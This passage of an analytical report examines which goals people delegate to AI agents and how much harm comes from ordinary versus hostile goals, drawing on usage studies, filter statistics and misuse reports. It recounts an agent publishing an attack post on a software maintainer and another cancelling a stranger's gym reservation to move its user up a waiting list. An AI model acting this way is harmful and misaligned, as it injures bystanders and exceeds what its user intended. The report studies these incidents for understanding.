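Shambaugh assigned probabilities to three explanations for the post. He gave 75% to the agent writing and publishing it without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it, 20% to the operator having ordered it or having expected and approved it, and 5% to a person pretending to be an agent. If the first explanation was right, he thought the truth was probably somewhere between the operator writing a combative SOUL.md and the agent editing its own file until it became combative.

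The best evidence that an agent was at work is its record of activity. With help from a reader, Shambaugh collected MJ Rathbun's actions on GitHub and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. The agent also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, in a style quite unlike the operator's statement. For example, its posts had straight apostrophes instead of the curly ones in the statement, which word processors produce.

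This is strong evidence that a person didn't type everything, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack. The operator could have sent one message at any point in those 59 hours, and the agent would have done the rest at the same speed and in the same style. Willison thought an OpenClaw bot might well do this on its own, but pointed out that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it. A commenter on Shambaugh's post suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack was so different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog.

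Shambaugh favours the 75% partly because of motive. Nobody could have known that the post would go viral, and someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably have attacked more people and not let the agent apologise. A similar case also makes an undirected attack a little more plausible. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent named Tom that wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. Agents with a blog may tend to respond to rejection this way, though an operator could also have asked for Tom's posts.

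Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think. If the operator did, one person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people and be very hard to trace. If nobody ordered it, agents may attack whoever is in their way. Both are bad for the victims, as he says, but the answer still matters for estimating how many ordinary users want to do harm. By his odds, there is about a one in four chance that a person wanted or approved the attack, which would make MJ Rathbun a case of deliberate misuse rather than carelessness.

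The other signs of intent are mixed. The agent had a specific victim, but that counts against the operator only if the operator chose him. The operator also put some effort into the setup, with a separate virtual machine, separate accounts for the agent and models from several companies. The virtual machine was a sensible precaution to protect personal data. The operator used several companies' models so that no single company would see everything the agent did, which is harder to explain as a precaution, although some people dislike being watched by their suppliers. The operator's anonymity is weak evidence, because by then many angry strangers were looking for someone to blame.

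The six days look worse because MJ Rathbun had told the operator that people were angry, and the operator had replied. The agent kept submitting code across GitHub, and the operator's statement did not explain why. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. That means the operator probably knew at some point that a real person was complaining and preferred to keep watching, which isn't the same as wanting to hurt Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it has since been inactive on GitHub.

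Most of this comes from the victim, Shambaugh, and one anonymous person. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists six reports, of which four are Shambaugh's own posts and a fifth is Ars Technica's retraction. Shambaugh was unusually careful for someone writing about an attack on himself, and set out the evidence against his preferred explanation. But no outsider has seen the operator's messages to the agent, which would settle the matter.

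### A place in a gym class

In a third case, from Australia, the user's goal was even more innocent. A man who works in the AI industry asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a gym class, and it found a flaw in the booking system that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent replied that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, "and it actually went through", which moved him up to third. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not put the other person back.

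This happened in April 2026 and became public in August, when Australia's ABC News reported it. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate published a warning about the incident (ASD, 2026), which it called an example of specification gaming, where an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The warning adds some authority, but it relies on the ABC's report and gives no sign of a separate investigation. The man has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to talk to the BBC, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The evidence is therefore weaker than in the MJ Rathbun case, where anyone could read the attack.

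If his account is accurate, there is strong evidence that he did not intend the harm, because he did not choose the victim and tried to reverse the harm as soon as he heard about it. He did ask to get ahead of three other people, and the agent may have had no fair way to do that. But many people would ask a receptionist for the same thing without expecting the receptionist to cross out a stranger's name.

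### Why the wording of a goal predicts harm poorly

ChaosGPT's goal was about as harmful as a goal can be, but the worst harm it did to anyone was an unpleasant tweet. Of the other two operators, one asked for bug fixes and the other for a place in a class, and both of their agents harmed a stranger. The difference is partly due to timing. ChaosGPT ran in 2023 and the others in 2026, when agents could do much more, so the comparison doesn't show that hostile goals are safe.

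But there are also reasons to expect that, even among equally capable agents, the harm an agent does won't match how harmful its goal sounds. An agent can only do harm through the actions available to it. ChaosGPT could search the web and post tweets, but neither brought the destruction of humanity measurably closer. Agents can often achieve smaller goals, and can often take harmful shortcuts to them. MJ Rathbun could publish a blog post about a maintainer, and the gym agent could cancel a reservation.

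Openly hostile wording is also more likely to make a model refuse. This gives people who really mean harm a reason to phrase their goals innocently, unlike people who are joking, who have a reason to sound as alarming as possible. ChaosGPT's helper refused, as GPT-4 had a few weeks earlier when Fall asked it to be a ruthless robot. A model has no reason to refuse a request to fix bugs, even if the agent later does something the model would have refused if asked directly. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude won't write an attack like the one on him if someone asks through their websites. One of his readers doubted that this meant much, because someone who wanted the attack would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, not a hit piece.

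The people who turn out to be in the agent's way also don't appear in the goal. MJ Rathbun's instructions don't mention Shambaugh, and the gym user presumably didn't know who was first on the list. How the agent treats such people depends on its standing instructions, the accounts it can use, and whether anyone checks its actions before it takes them. In MJ Rathbun's case, "Don't stand down" and "dont ask me" would have been a better warning than anything in the goal, though we only know to look at those lines because of what the agent did next. Many operators have probably written something similar without trouble.

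Ordinary goals can cause most of the harm even if each hostile goal is far more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 hostile goals leads to an injury, compared with one in 10,000 ordinary goals. If users give agents 1,000 hostile goals and a million ordinary ones, the hostile goals lead to 10 injuries and the ordinary ones to 100. Blocking every hostile goal would then prevent 10 of the 110 injuries. Attributing all 110 to malice would overstate the injuries it caused by a factor of eleven, even if every hostile goal was sincere.

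## What usage records and surveys show people delegate

To work out how much harm comes from ordinary goals and how much from hostile ones, we need to know how often people give agents each kind. No such count seems to exist for spring 2023, but since late 2025 several companies have published usage records for their own agents, and researchers have surveyed users and collected what users write online. Each of these sources leaves out some people and some requests.

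### Documents, coursework and shopping

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click through pages, send emails and book flights. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched it on 9 July 2025. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines how people used it up to 22 October. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity, which gave them data no outsider could get, but their employer had an interest in showing that people do worthwhile things with its product.

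The paper draws on hundreds of millions of interactions, but these include ordinary questions that needed no agent, and the paper uses them mainly to measure growth and compare groups of users. To find out what people wanted from the agent, it classifies all the "agentic queries" made by a random sample of 100,000 agent users. A query counted as agentic if it led the agent to control the browser or act in another application, such as email, but not if it led only to a web search.

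The classification has three levels: topic, subtopic and task. The researchers built it by grouping a sample of requests with similar meanings, summarising each group, and then merging and splitting the groups by hand. A model sorted the remaining requests. For example, a request to unsubscribe from frequent promotional emails falls under the topic of productivity and the subtopic of email management, and involves the tasks of searching emails and unsubscribing.

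| Topic | Share of agent requests | Largest subtopic, with its share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36.2% | Editing documents and forms (7.8%) |
| Learning | 20.8% | Courses (12.9%) |
| Media | 15.8% | Social media and messaging (6.7%) |
| Shopping | 10.0% | Goods (8.9%) |
| Jobs and careers | 7.1% | Professional networking (3.6%) |
| Travel | 6.7% | Flights and transport (2.7%) |
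| Other | 3.4% | |

The most common of the 90 tasks was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of all requests and 26.5% of students' requests. That label covers both students who want a hint and students who want the agent to fill in a graded quiz, so a fair amount of this use may be cheating. Of all requests, 55% were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education.

Users' first requests leaned more towards travel and media, and their later ones towards productivity, learning and careers. Perhaps people try an agent on something light before they trust it with work. But the study covers only three and a half months, a period when the autumn term began and Perplexity was promoting Comet on campuses. In the short run people mostly stuck to one topic, though they were least likely to do so with travel.

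The shares reflect keen early users more than the public. People with access from the first day were 4.3% of Comet's users but made 18.9% of the agent requests. They made about nine times as many requests per person as those who got access in October. Most first-day users either paid for Perplexity's $200-a-month plan or came from a waiting list. When the company surveyed some early users in November, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older who worked full-time in the technology industry.

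Office workers delegate more business operations than software development. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Claude Cowork, the company's agent for people who don't want to type commands into a terminal. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business operations, such as combining scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets. Writing drafts, slides and proposals came second at 16.4%. Software development made up 8.7%, and personal use about 5%.

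Most of the gap between 5% personal use in Cowork and 55% in Comet probably comes from sampling. Anthropic sampled organisations, while Perplexity left out its business customers, so neither figure is an estimate for agents in general. Anthropic also had no separate categories for finance, marketing or personnel work, which helps to explain why "business operations" was so large. Category shares shifted around 11 May, apparently because the labelling system changed rather than what people were doing, so Anthropic used only the weeks after that.

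Much of the published information about Meta's Muse looks more like the evidence from 2023. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) describes an agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips, which shows what Meta hopes people will want. *10 ways to use Metas Muse AI app* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a Mashable article, mentions that Muse obtained a $250 credit after a seven-hour flight delay and, on a call, waited on hold until a person answered. These are plausible errands, but they don't show what most people use Muse for. Dots has been widely available for even less time than Muse.

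### Tool calls, goals and people

Software appears to make up a much larger share of agent use when researchers count agents' actions instead of users' requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, made through the public API that lets other companies' programs use Anthropic's Claude models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

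Software can account for half of the tool calls with a much smaller share of the people and goals. Suppose 100 people each ask an agent to book a restaurant, which takes three tool calls, and one programmer asks for a new feature, which takes 300. Half of the 600 tool calls are then for software, but they come from one person with one goal out of 101. Anthropic points out this bias but couldn't correct for it, because it has no reliable way to tell which API calls belong to the same job.

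API customers are also often companies that have built a product on Claude. When a shop's customer service agent looks up an order, the shop wrote the agent's instructions and the shopper asked the question, so it isn't obvious whether the tool call should count towards the shop's goal or the shopper's.

An agent's share of users can be much smaller than its share of output. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI built for programming and that people now also use to draft documents and analyse data. All six authors work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users with individual accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens (the fragments of words that models write) that individual users got from Codex and ChatGPT together. In organisations,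 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output.

An ordinary person with a ChatGPT account in June was therefore very unlikely to be using Codex, although ChatGPT itself can do some of what an agent does. In one week, about 22% of ChatGPT exchanges involved at least one tool, such as a web search. OpenAI also publishes regular figures on individual ChatGPT accounts that separate questions from requests to do something. Such a request may only be to write a paragraph, so these figures don't count agent goals either.

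The balance may change quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), people who aren't developers are the fastest-growing group. Requests are also getting larger. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. Axios notes that a model estimated these times, using a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their requests, which presumably leaves out people who wanted to hide their projects.

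*How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides less direct evidence of people's goals. It analyses 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an agent to something outside it, such as a calendar, a browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. Tools for software and IT made up 67% of those published and 90% of downloads. Tools that let an agent act, instead of just reading or analysing, grew from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months.

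Downloads, like GitHub stars, don't measure use, and a company's automated systems can download the same tool many times. The number of tools isn't a reliable sign of human interest either, because agents now help to build them. AISI detected AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and in 55% a year later. An agent can also use the same browser tool to book a table or post abuse, so the type of tool doesn't show what the user wanted. The analysis is good evidence that agents can reach more than they could in 2024, which affects how much harm a bad goal could do, but it shows very little about which goals people have.

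### How much control people give up

Surveys can ask about tasks that people haven't yet given to an agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from finding a recipe to getting support in distress, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area. People were more willing to hand over tasks involving communication and travel than those involving physical health, mental health and work.

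Respondents were more willing to delegate a task when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before, or expected to save money, and less willing when they thought they would lose some personal fulfilment. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas but were not clearly related to willingness once the researchers had allowed for the other factors. In their written answers, respondents often said the agent could do most of the work as long as they made the final decision themselves.

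People's willingness to delegate a task to an agent is a poor predictor of how often they do it. Travel was among the most acceptable areas in the survey, yet it made up 6.7% of requests in Comet. Most people plan a trip only a few times a year, so they may be happy to delegate all the planning and still make few requests. Work was among the less acceptable areas, but people who delegate a tedious spreadsheet every day will appear often in the usage records, even if they would never let an agent negotiate their salary.

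People's use of Comet matches their wish to keep the final decision. Yang and colleagues found that 93% of flight requests involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. For hotels and other lodging, 5.5% involved booking. About a fifth of requests to shop for goods had the agent put something in the basket, and fewer than one in twenty had it make the purchase. People also look at many more flights than they buy when they shop without an agent, so caution doesn't explain all of the difference.

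Anthropic found a similar pattern in a sample of its tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The gym agent's cancellation of a stranger's booking would presumably count as irreversible too. Claude made these judgements, and staff who checked them found that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high.

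Programmers give up more control with practice. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still supervising it. Checking code is fairly easy, though, and people may not supervise a medical or financial agent as effectively.

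The product affects how much people delegate even when they want the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post in Claude's chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single instruction. Some of the difference may be due to who uses Claude Code, but the single instruction doesn't show that people there have a stronger wish to be rid of the work.

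No single company can see everything that OpenClaw's operators ask for, but operators describe some of it in their own posts. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw. A model picked out those in which people described their own experience and sorted 73,093 of them by what mattered most to the writer. Autonomy and dependability came first, at about 20% each, followed by affordability at 14%.

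The study counted what people cared about rather than which tasks they gave the agent, so it doesn't show how many wanted their email sorted, for example. It does show much about how they felt about handing over control. In the group of posts that was mostly about autonomy, 77% described getting what the writer valued, compared with 44% in posts about what the agent could reach, such as private files and accounts. Many users gave the agent more access after it succeeded. One was arranging a phone number for their agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital".

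Others found that the agent was doing things nobody had asked for. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. In a count of requests to the model, those checks would probably outnumber the user's own requests.

Posts like these can show what happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and separately asked 73 experienced users about specific kinds of failure. Neither the posts nor the users' unprompted memories gave a reliable idea of how common each kind was. People post about what is surprising or infuriating, and the users had forgotten many failures until the researchers described them. The same is probably true of goals,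 since few people will remember or write about routine tasks such as renaming files.

Researchers can watch people directly in a controlled study, but they usually pick the tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks that the researchers had set. This is a reasonable way to study trust, but it can't show what the students would have asked OpenClaw to do at home.

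### What became of "make money"

The most famous goal of 2023, making money, is hard to find in the usage records, at least in its old form, even though agents can now open accounts, build websites and place trades. Investments and banking made up 2.25% of agent requests in Comet, and most of these asked the agent to summarise or analyse investment information. Requests to buy or sell stocks were 0.18% of all agent requests.

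Completing job applications made up 2.3% of all requests, about thirteen times the share for trading stocks. More than 9% of requests were on LinkedIn, which ranked behind only Google's document tools and email. About 0.5% were shopping requests on the pages where Shopify merchants run their online shops. Comet users who wanted to make money with an agent seem mostly to have used it to look for a job or help with a business they already had, unlike people who gave GPT-4 $100 and followed its instructions.

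The 2023 anecdotes and the Comet categories can't show that demand for easy money fell, because neither measures it. Someone who has an agent build a side business will make requests about documents, spreadsheets and social media posts, and the model will classify them under those headings. Yang and colleagues also excluded the sample requests that Comet shows to new users. Auto-GPT's samples were about getting rich, so some of the difference is between what people chose and what the software suggested. Comet users may still have taken ideas from Perplexity's published examples, one of which was to apply for open job listings.

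Trading shows up more clearly among people who build their own agents. Anthropic found a group of tool calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. The group's autonomy score, 7.7 out of 10, was among the highest. Anthropic doesn't say how large the group was, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. AISI counted 46 tool packages that could make payments as of January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, concentrated in cryptocurrency. Developers apparently expect demand for these packages, but many may have hardly any users.

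Some people with regular jobs may be using AI in their free time to work on a side business or a trading program. In Anthropic's records, conversations about starting a business peaked on Saturdays and Sundays, while those about job applications fell. Algorithmic trading was among the Claude Code uses that grew most at weekends, along with gaming and designing AI agents. Some of the increase occurs because people do less office work at weekends, which raises the share of other uses even if nobody does more of them.

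People still want agents to make them money, but they tend to ask for a specific step, such as rewriting a product description. Such a request is more likely to work than a request to get rich, and people may stop making the broader request as they learn what agents are good at. These figures don't measure whether anyone made a profit.

### Where harmful requests would appear

The researchers did not create a Comet category for harmful requests. To check the model's sorting, they had people label 1,000 requests by hand, drawn from a set already "classified as containing no harmful content". Perplexity therefore had some way of marking requests as harmful, but the paper doesn't report how many it marked or whether the researchers removed them from the sample behind the main results.

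Any misuse left in the data would mostly have ended up in ordinary categories. A threatening message to a former partner would count as a social media message, and a fraudulent invoice as a document. The "Other" category, at 3.4%, might contain some of the stranger requests, but it isn't an upper limit on misuse. The model that sorted the requests also didn't see users' own words. It received a rewritten description of what each user wanted, which protects privacy but probably removes much of what would help distinguish a joke from a serious request.

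The study's exclusions also matter more for measuring misuse than for measuring shopping. The study excluded everything typed in incognito mode and everyone who had opted out of having their data kept for training or had deleted their account. There were good privacy reasons for this, but people who expected to be ashamed of a request, or to get into trouble for it, would be more likely than others to take one of those precautions.

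Anthropic's study of tool calls comes closer to measuring harm, because Claude scored each call for risk from 1 to 10. The score reflects how bad the consequences could be, not whether anyone wanted them, so a careless change to a hospital's software could score about the same as a deliberate attack on it. Anthropic then reported averages for groups of similar calls and left out any group with too few calls or customers. The results would therefore omit a use that only a handful of people have, and serious misuse by ordinary users may well be that rare.

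The Cowork categories that Anthropic names are all kinds of work or leisure, and none is for harmful requests. AISI sorted tools by the occupations they could help with, so a tool for writing phishing emails would fall in the same group as one for writing newsletters.

Asking users doesn't reliably reveal harmful goals such as scams. Wheeler and colleagues came up with their scenarios themselves and focused on chores, health and money. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about agents that failed their users, which would miss agents that successfully helped with a scam. People running a successful scam also have good reason not to describe it on Reddit. If one of them did, the scheme that Ma and colleagues used would presumably classify that person only as a satisfied user who values autonomy.

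## How much recorded use is harmful

No provider seems to have published what share of its agents' goals are harmful. Companies and researchers have instead counted risky tool calls, blocked websites, custom chatbots, posts by agents and banned accounts. The rate for one of these can't be used as the rate for another, and several of the rates depend heavily on the settings of an automatic filter.

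### The riskiest tool calls

Most of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled scored low for risk. The group with the highest average, 6.0 out of 10, involved agents hiding code that steals access keys inside what looked like ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many of the data thefts in its sample were evaluations, in which someone stages a theft to see what the model will do, but it doesn't say how many. Claude judged each call separately, and a staged theft can look exactly like a real one.

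The other four groups that Anthropic lists as riskiest involve moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), showing patients' medical records to people who ask for them (4.4), responding to fires (3.6), and installing bug fixes on live websites (3.6). A mistake in these jobs could hurt someone, but nothing suggests that the people who set them up wanted that. Only one of the five groups involves something that would normally be wrong, and security testers may account for much of it.

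Scoring calls one at a time could also miss harassment, because each of 200 messages to the same person may look ordinary by itself. Anthropic describes the higher-risk actions as rare but doesn't give the size of any group, so we can't calculate a rate of harmful use even for its own customers.

### Phishing sites made with an app builder

Lovable is an agent that builds a website or an app from a written description. Some people use it for phishing, which means tricking victims into typing their passwords or card numbers into a fake page. Lovable says it blocks about 1,000 projects a day for breaking its rules against phishing, malware, impersonation and other misuse. It also says its staff took down more than 300 sites in two weeks. The email security company Proofpoint has detected tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses as threats each month since February 2025.

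Emailing strangers a fake login page is harder to explain as curiosity than anything in Anthropic's sample. Companies send their own employees fake phishing emails as training, but a person who sends such a page to strangers nearly always wants their passwords. Building and sending the page also takes real effort, so this is demand for misuse.

The figures are much weaker evidence of how common such people are. Without the total number of projects, we can't tell whether 1,000 a day is a tenth of what people try to build with Lovable or a thousandth. Proofpoint counted web addresses, and one person can create many of them. One campaign from February 2025 included hundreds of thousands of messages, which looks more like somebody's business than an ordinary user's first attempt.

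### How a filter produces a rate

Companies can't read every request, so they rely on filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the filter, called a classifier, that the company built for its Fable 5 model. Staff wrote rules about which requests to allow or block, developed training examples from the rules, and trained a smaller AI system on those examples. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately leaves a safety margin, so the classifier also flags some requests that are very likely harmless.

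When harmful requests are rare, even a good filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the 1,094 flagged requests are harmful. Counting every flagged request as misuse would give a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

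The number of flags also understates changes in real misuse. If harmful requests rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 of the 100,000, the same filter would flag 950 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, less than double the previous number of flags.

In principle, researchers can correct for this. If *f* is the share of requests flagged, *c* the share of harmful requests the filter catches and *a* the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then the true share of harmful requests is (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*). In the first example that is (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), or 0.1%, the correct figure. But the answer is very sensitive to *a*. A researcher who believed *a* was 0.9% would get about 0.2%, double the true share, and one who believed it was 1.1% would get a negative number. Measuring *a* that precisely on real traffic would be hard.

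Companies also change their filters in ways that shift the share of use flagged by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including ones about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 it introduced a narrower one that cut biology flags by about 85% in its tests. That drop is no evidence that fewer users meant harm. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, repeats an early Anthropic figure that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Because the filter was so broad, this figure shows very little about how many people meant harm.

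Flags are even harder to interpret for agents, which read a lot of text their operators have never seen. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on its Opus 5 models cover files, search results and anything else the model reads. An agent summarising the news could set off a filter by opening an article about a chemical attack.

### Custom GPTs that break OpenAI's rules

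Chat records are the nearest substitute for a count of agents' goals. Researchers have long used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, but asking a chatbot for a violent story is very different from telling a program to act. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose and can publish in OpenAI's store, are a closer match because writing their instructions is a little like writing a SOUL.md. The match is still imperfect, because about 80% of the custom GPTs that broke the rules used no tools.

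Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTRACKER*, searched OpenAI's GPT Store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using the 10,000 most common English words, and found 755,297 custom GPTs. A model scored each one's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's rules. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 3,166 that scored highest and kept only those that both thought broke the rules. That left 2,051, or 0.27% of the total, compared with 0.42% before the review.

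Many of these 2,051 GPTs are not what people usually have in mind when they worry about AI misuse. Most of the 544 in the fraud category seem to have been for disguising AI-written text as human writing to get past detection software, which is useful for cheating on an essay. The 338 listed under economic harm were largely about sports betting. There were also 148 for malware and 156 for physical harm, a category that includes weapons, but the physical harm GPTs averaged only 57 conversations each. A single GPT for disguising AI text had about 300,000 conversations, roughly two-fifths of the total for all 2,051.

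Shen and colleagues probably missed builders who hid what they were doing, since they judged custom GPTs by their builders' descriptions. They partly made up for this by checking the web addresses in all 755,297 custom GPTs, and found 446 that linked to malicious sites, some posing as new trading platforms. They also couldn't find custom GPTs that people had kept private, and OpenAI's reviewers had presumably rejected others before they reached the store.

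The rate is somewhat higher for builders than for GPTs. The 2,051 GPTs came from 1,634 builders, about 0.6% of all builders in the study. Of those builders, 92% had made only one, but one made 97 in four hours, all for getting past AI detectors.

Only five builders created similar GPTs after OpenAI removed theirs, although most of the removals came about a month before the study's data ended, so others may have done so later. Few seem to have worried about blame. About 7.8% had linked a LinkedIn account to their profile, compared with 5.5% of other builders, and a person who publishes a betting assistant under their own name probably doesn't think of it as misuse.

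### Ten people or five hundred

Suppose 10,000 people use an agent and make 500 harmful requests between them. Ten people may have made 50 each, or 500 people may have made one each. The share of requests that are harmful is the same in both cases, but the share of users who made a harmful request is 0.1% in the first and 5% in the second.

The ten people's persistence suggests that they want the outcome, while most of the 500 may only have been curious. A company could stop nearly all further requests from the ten by closing their accounts, but closing the 500 accounts would achieve little if their owners had already lost interest.

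The 500 could still include more people who intend harm than the persistent ten. Even if all ten intend harm, they would be outnumbered if just 4% of the 500 did, since that is twenty people. A single request can also come from either a curious person who gave up or a malicious one who got what they wanted and had no reason to ask again.

Both patterns appear on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a model to classify 228,684 posts from late January to mid-February 2026. The largest group of malicious posts was about 207 promotions of a trading scam from two accounts. Another group was about 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links, from 112 accounts. One person can run many agents, so those accounts may belong to fewer than 112 people. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same owner published 7,179 spam posts, including almost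 5,000 in one minute. If the model classed all of them as harmful, those two accounts produced about 17% of the harmful posts in the study.

10a Labs reports that 18.28% of the posts were harmful, but most of these were "manipulative", a category that includes emotional pressure and anti-human rhetoric. Its human reviewers also disagreed with the model most often about this category. Malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, were 1.48% of the total, and a security expert reviewed them. Neither figure measures how often users give agents harmful goals, because some operators on Moltbook may know as little about their agents' posts as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to.

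### Eleven million banned accounts

The largest number anyone could cite as evidence of misuse comes from Anthropic's regular enforcement reports. The company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July edition (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many.

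Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason. In the 2025 editions, it attributed them to breaches of its usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. The 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so the 11.4 million could include a person in an unsupported country who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. But the January edition already had the broader description, so the new wording doesn't explain the jump that followed.

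Many of the accounts may not belong to separate people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that open accounts in bulk for customers who can't get Claude directly, mainly AI companies in China that want to copy what it can do. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it, so the total can keep rising even if no more people are involved.

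Appeals don't reveal much about how many bans were mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. But there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and the users who appeal are not typical of those who are banned. A reseller with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent person may open a new account or go to another company instead.

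According to the July edition, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same six months to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file to a known abuse image. Such matching is far less prone to false alarms than a model's judgement of what a sentence means. One person may account for several reports, and uploading an image is not the same as giving an agent a goal, but these are thousands of serious cases that can't be dismissed as jokes or tests.

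### Who appears in the misuse reports

AI companies also publish detailed accounts of people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware companies, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so the report would leave out minor misuse such as a single attempt to get a classmate's password.

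OpenAI's reports also focus on harmful use. Both cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) involve groups of accounts that probably originated in China and that posed as Americans or other ordinary people on social media. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. This total doesn't give a rate either, because a network can contain any number of accounts and people, and OpenAI chose which networks to report.

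A person who asks an AI for help with a scam may not want the scam to happen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network, very likely operating from Cambodia, in which some users produced text that hinted at human trafficking and forced labour. Criminal groups in the region are known to lure workers with promises of real jobs and then trap them through debt. OpenAI could not determine each person's circumstances. A usage record would show such a worker making the same request repeatedly, which would be a good sign of malice in an ordinary user.

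OpenAI has offered one comparison that covers ordinary users as well as networks. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the company's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, with millions of scam-checking interactions a month. If OpenAI counted both uses the same way, people were using ChatGPT to run scams at least several hundred thousand times a month. Gangs running scams all day could easily account for most of that, and the ratio doesn't separate them from people who tried it once.

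Professionals are also becoming harder to tell from everyone else. Anthropic's investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a clue to who was behind it, but they say it no longer works as one. Individuals using Claude kept up attacks on many victims that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. A future report could therefore include both a spy agency and someone with no criminal background or special training, and their attacks alone might not show which was which.

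### A small share of a billion users

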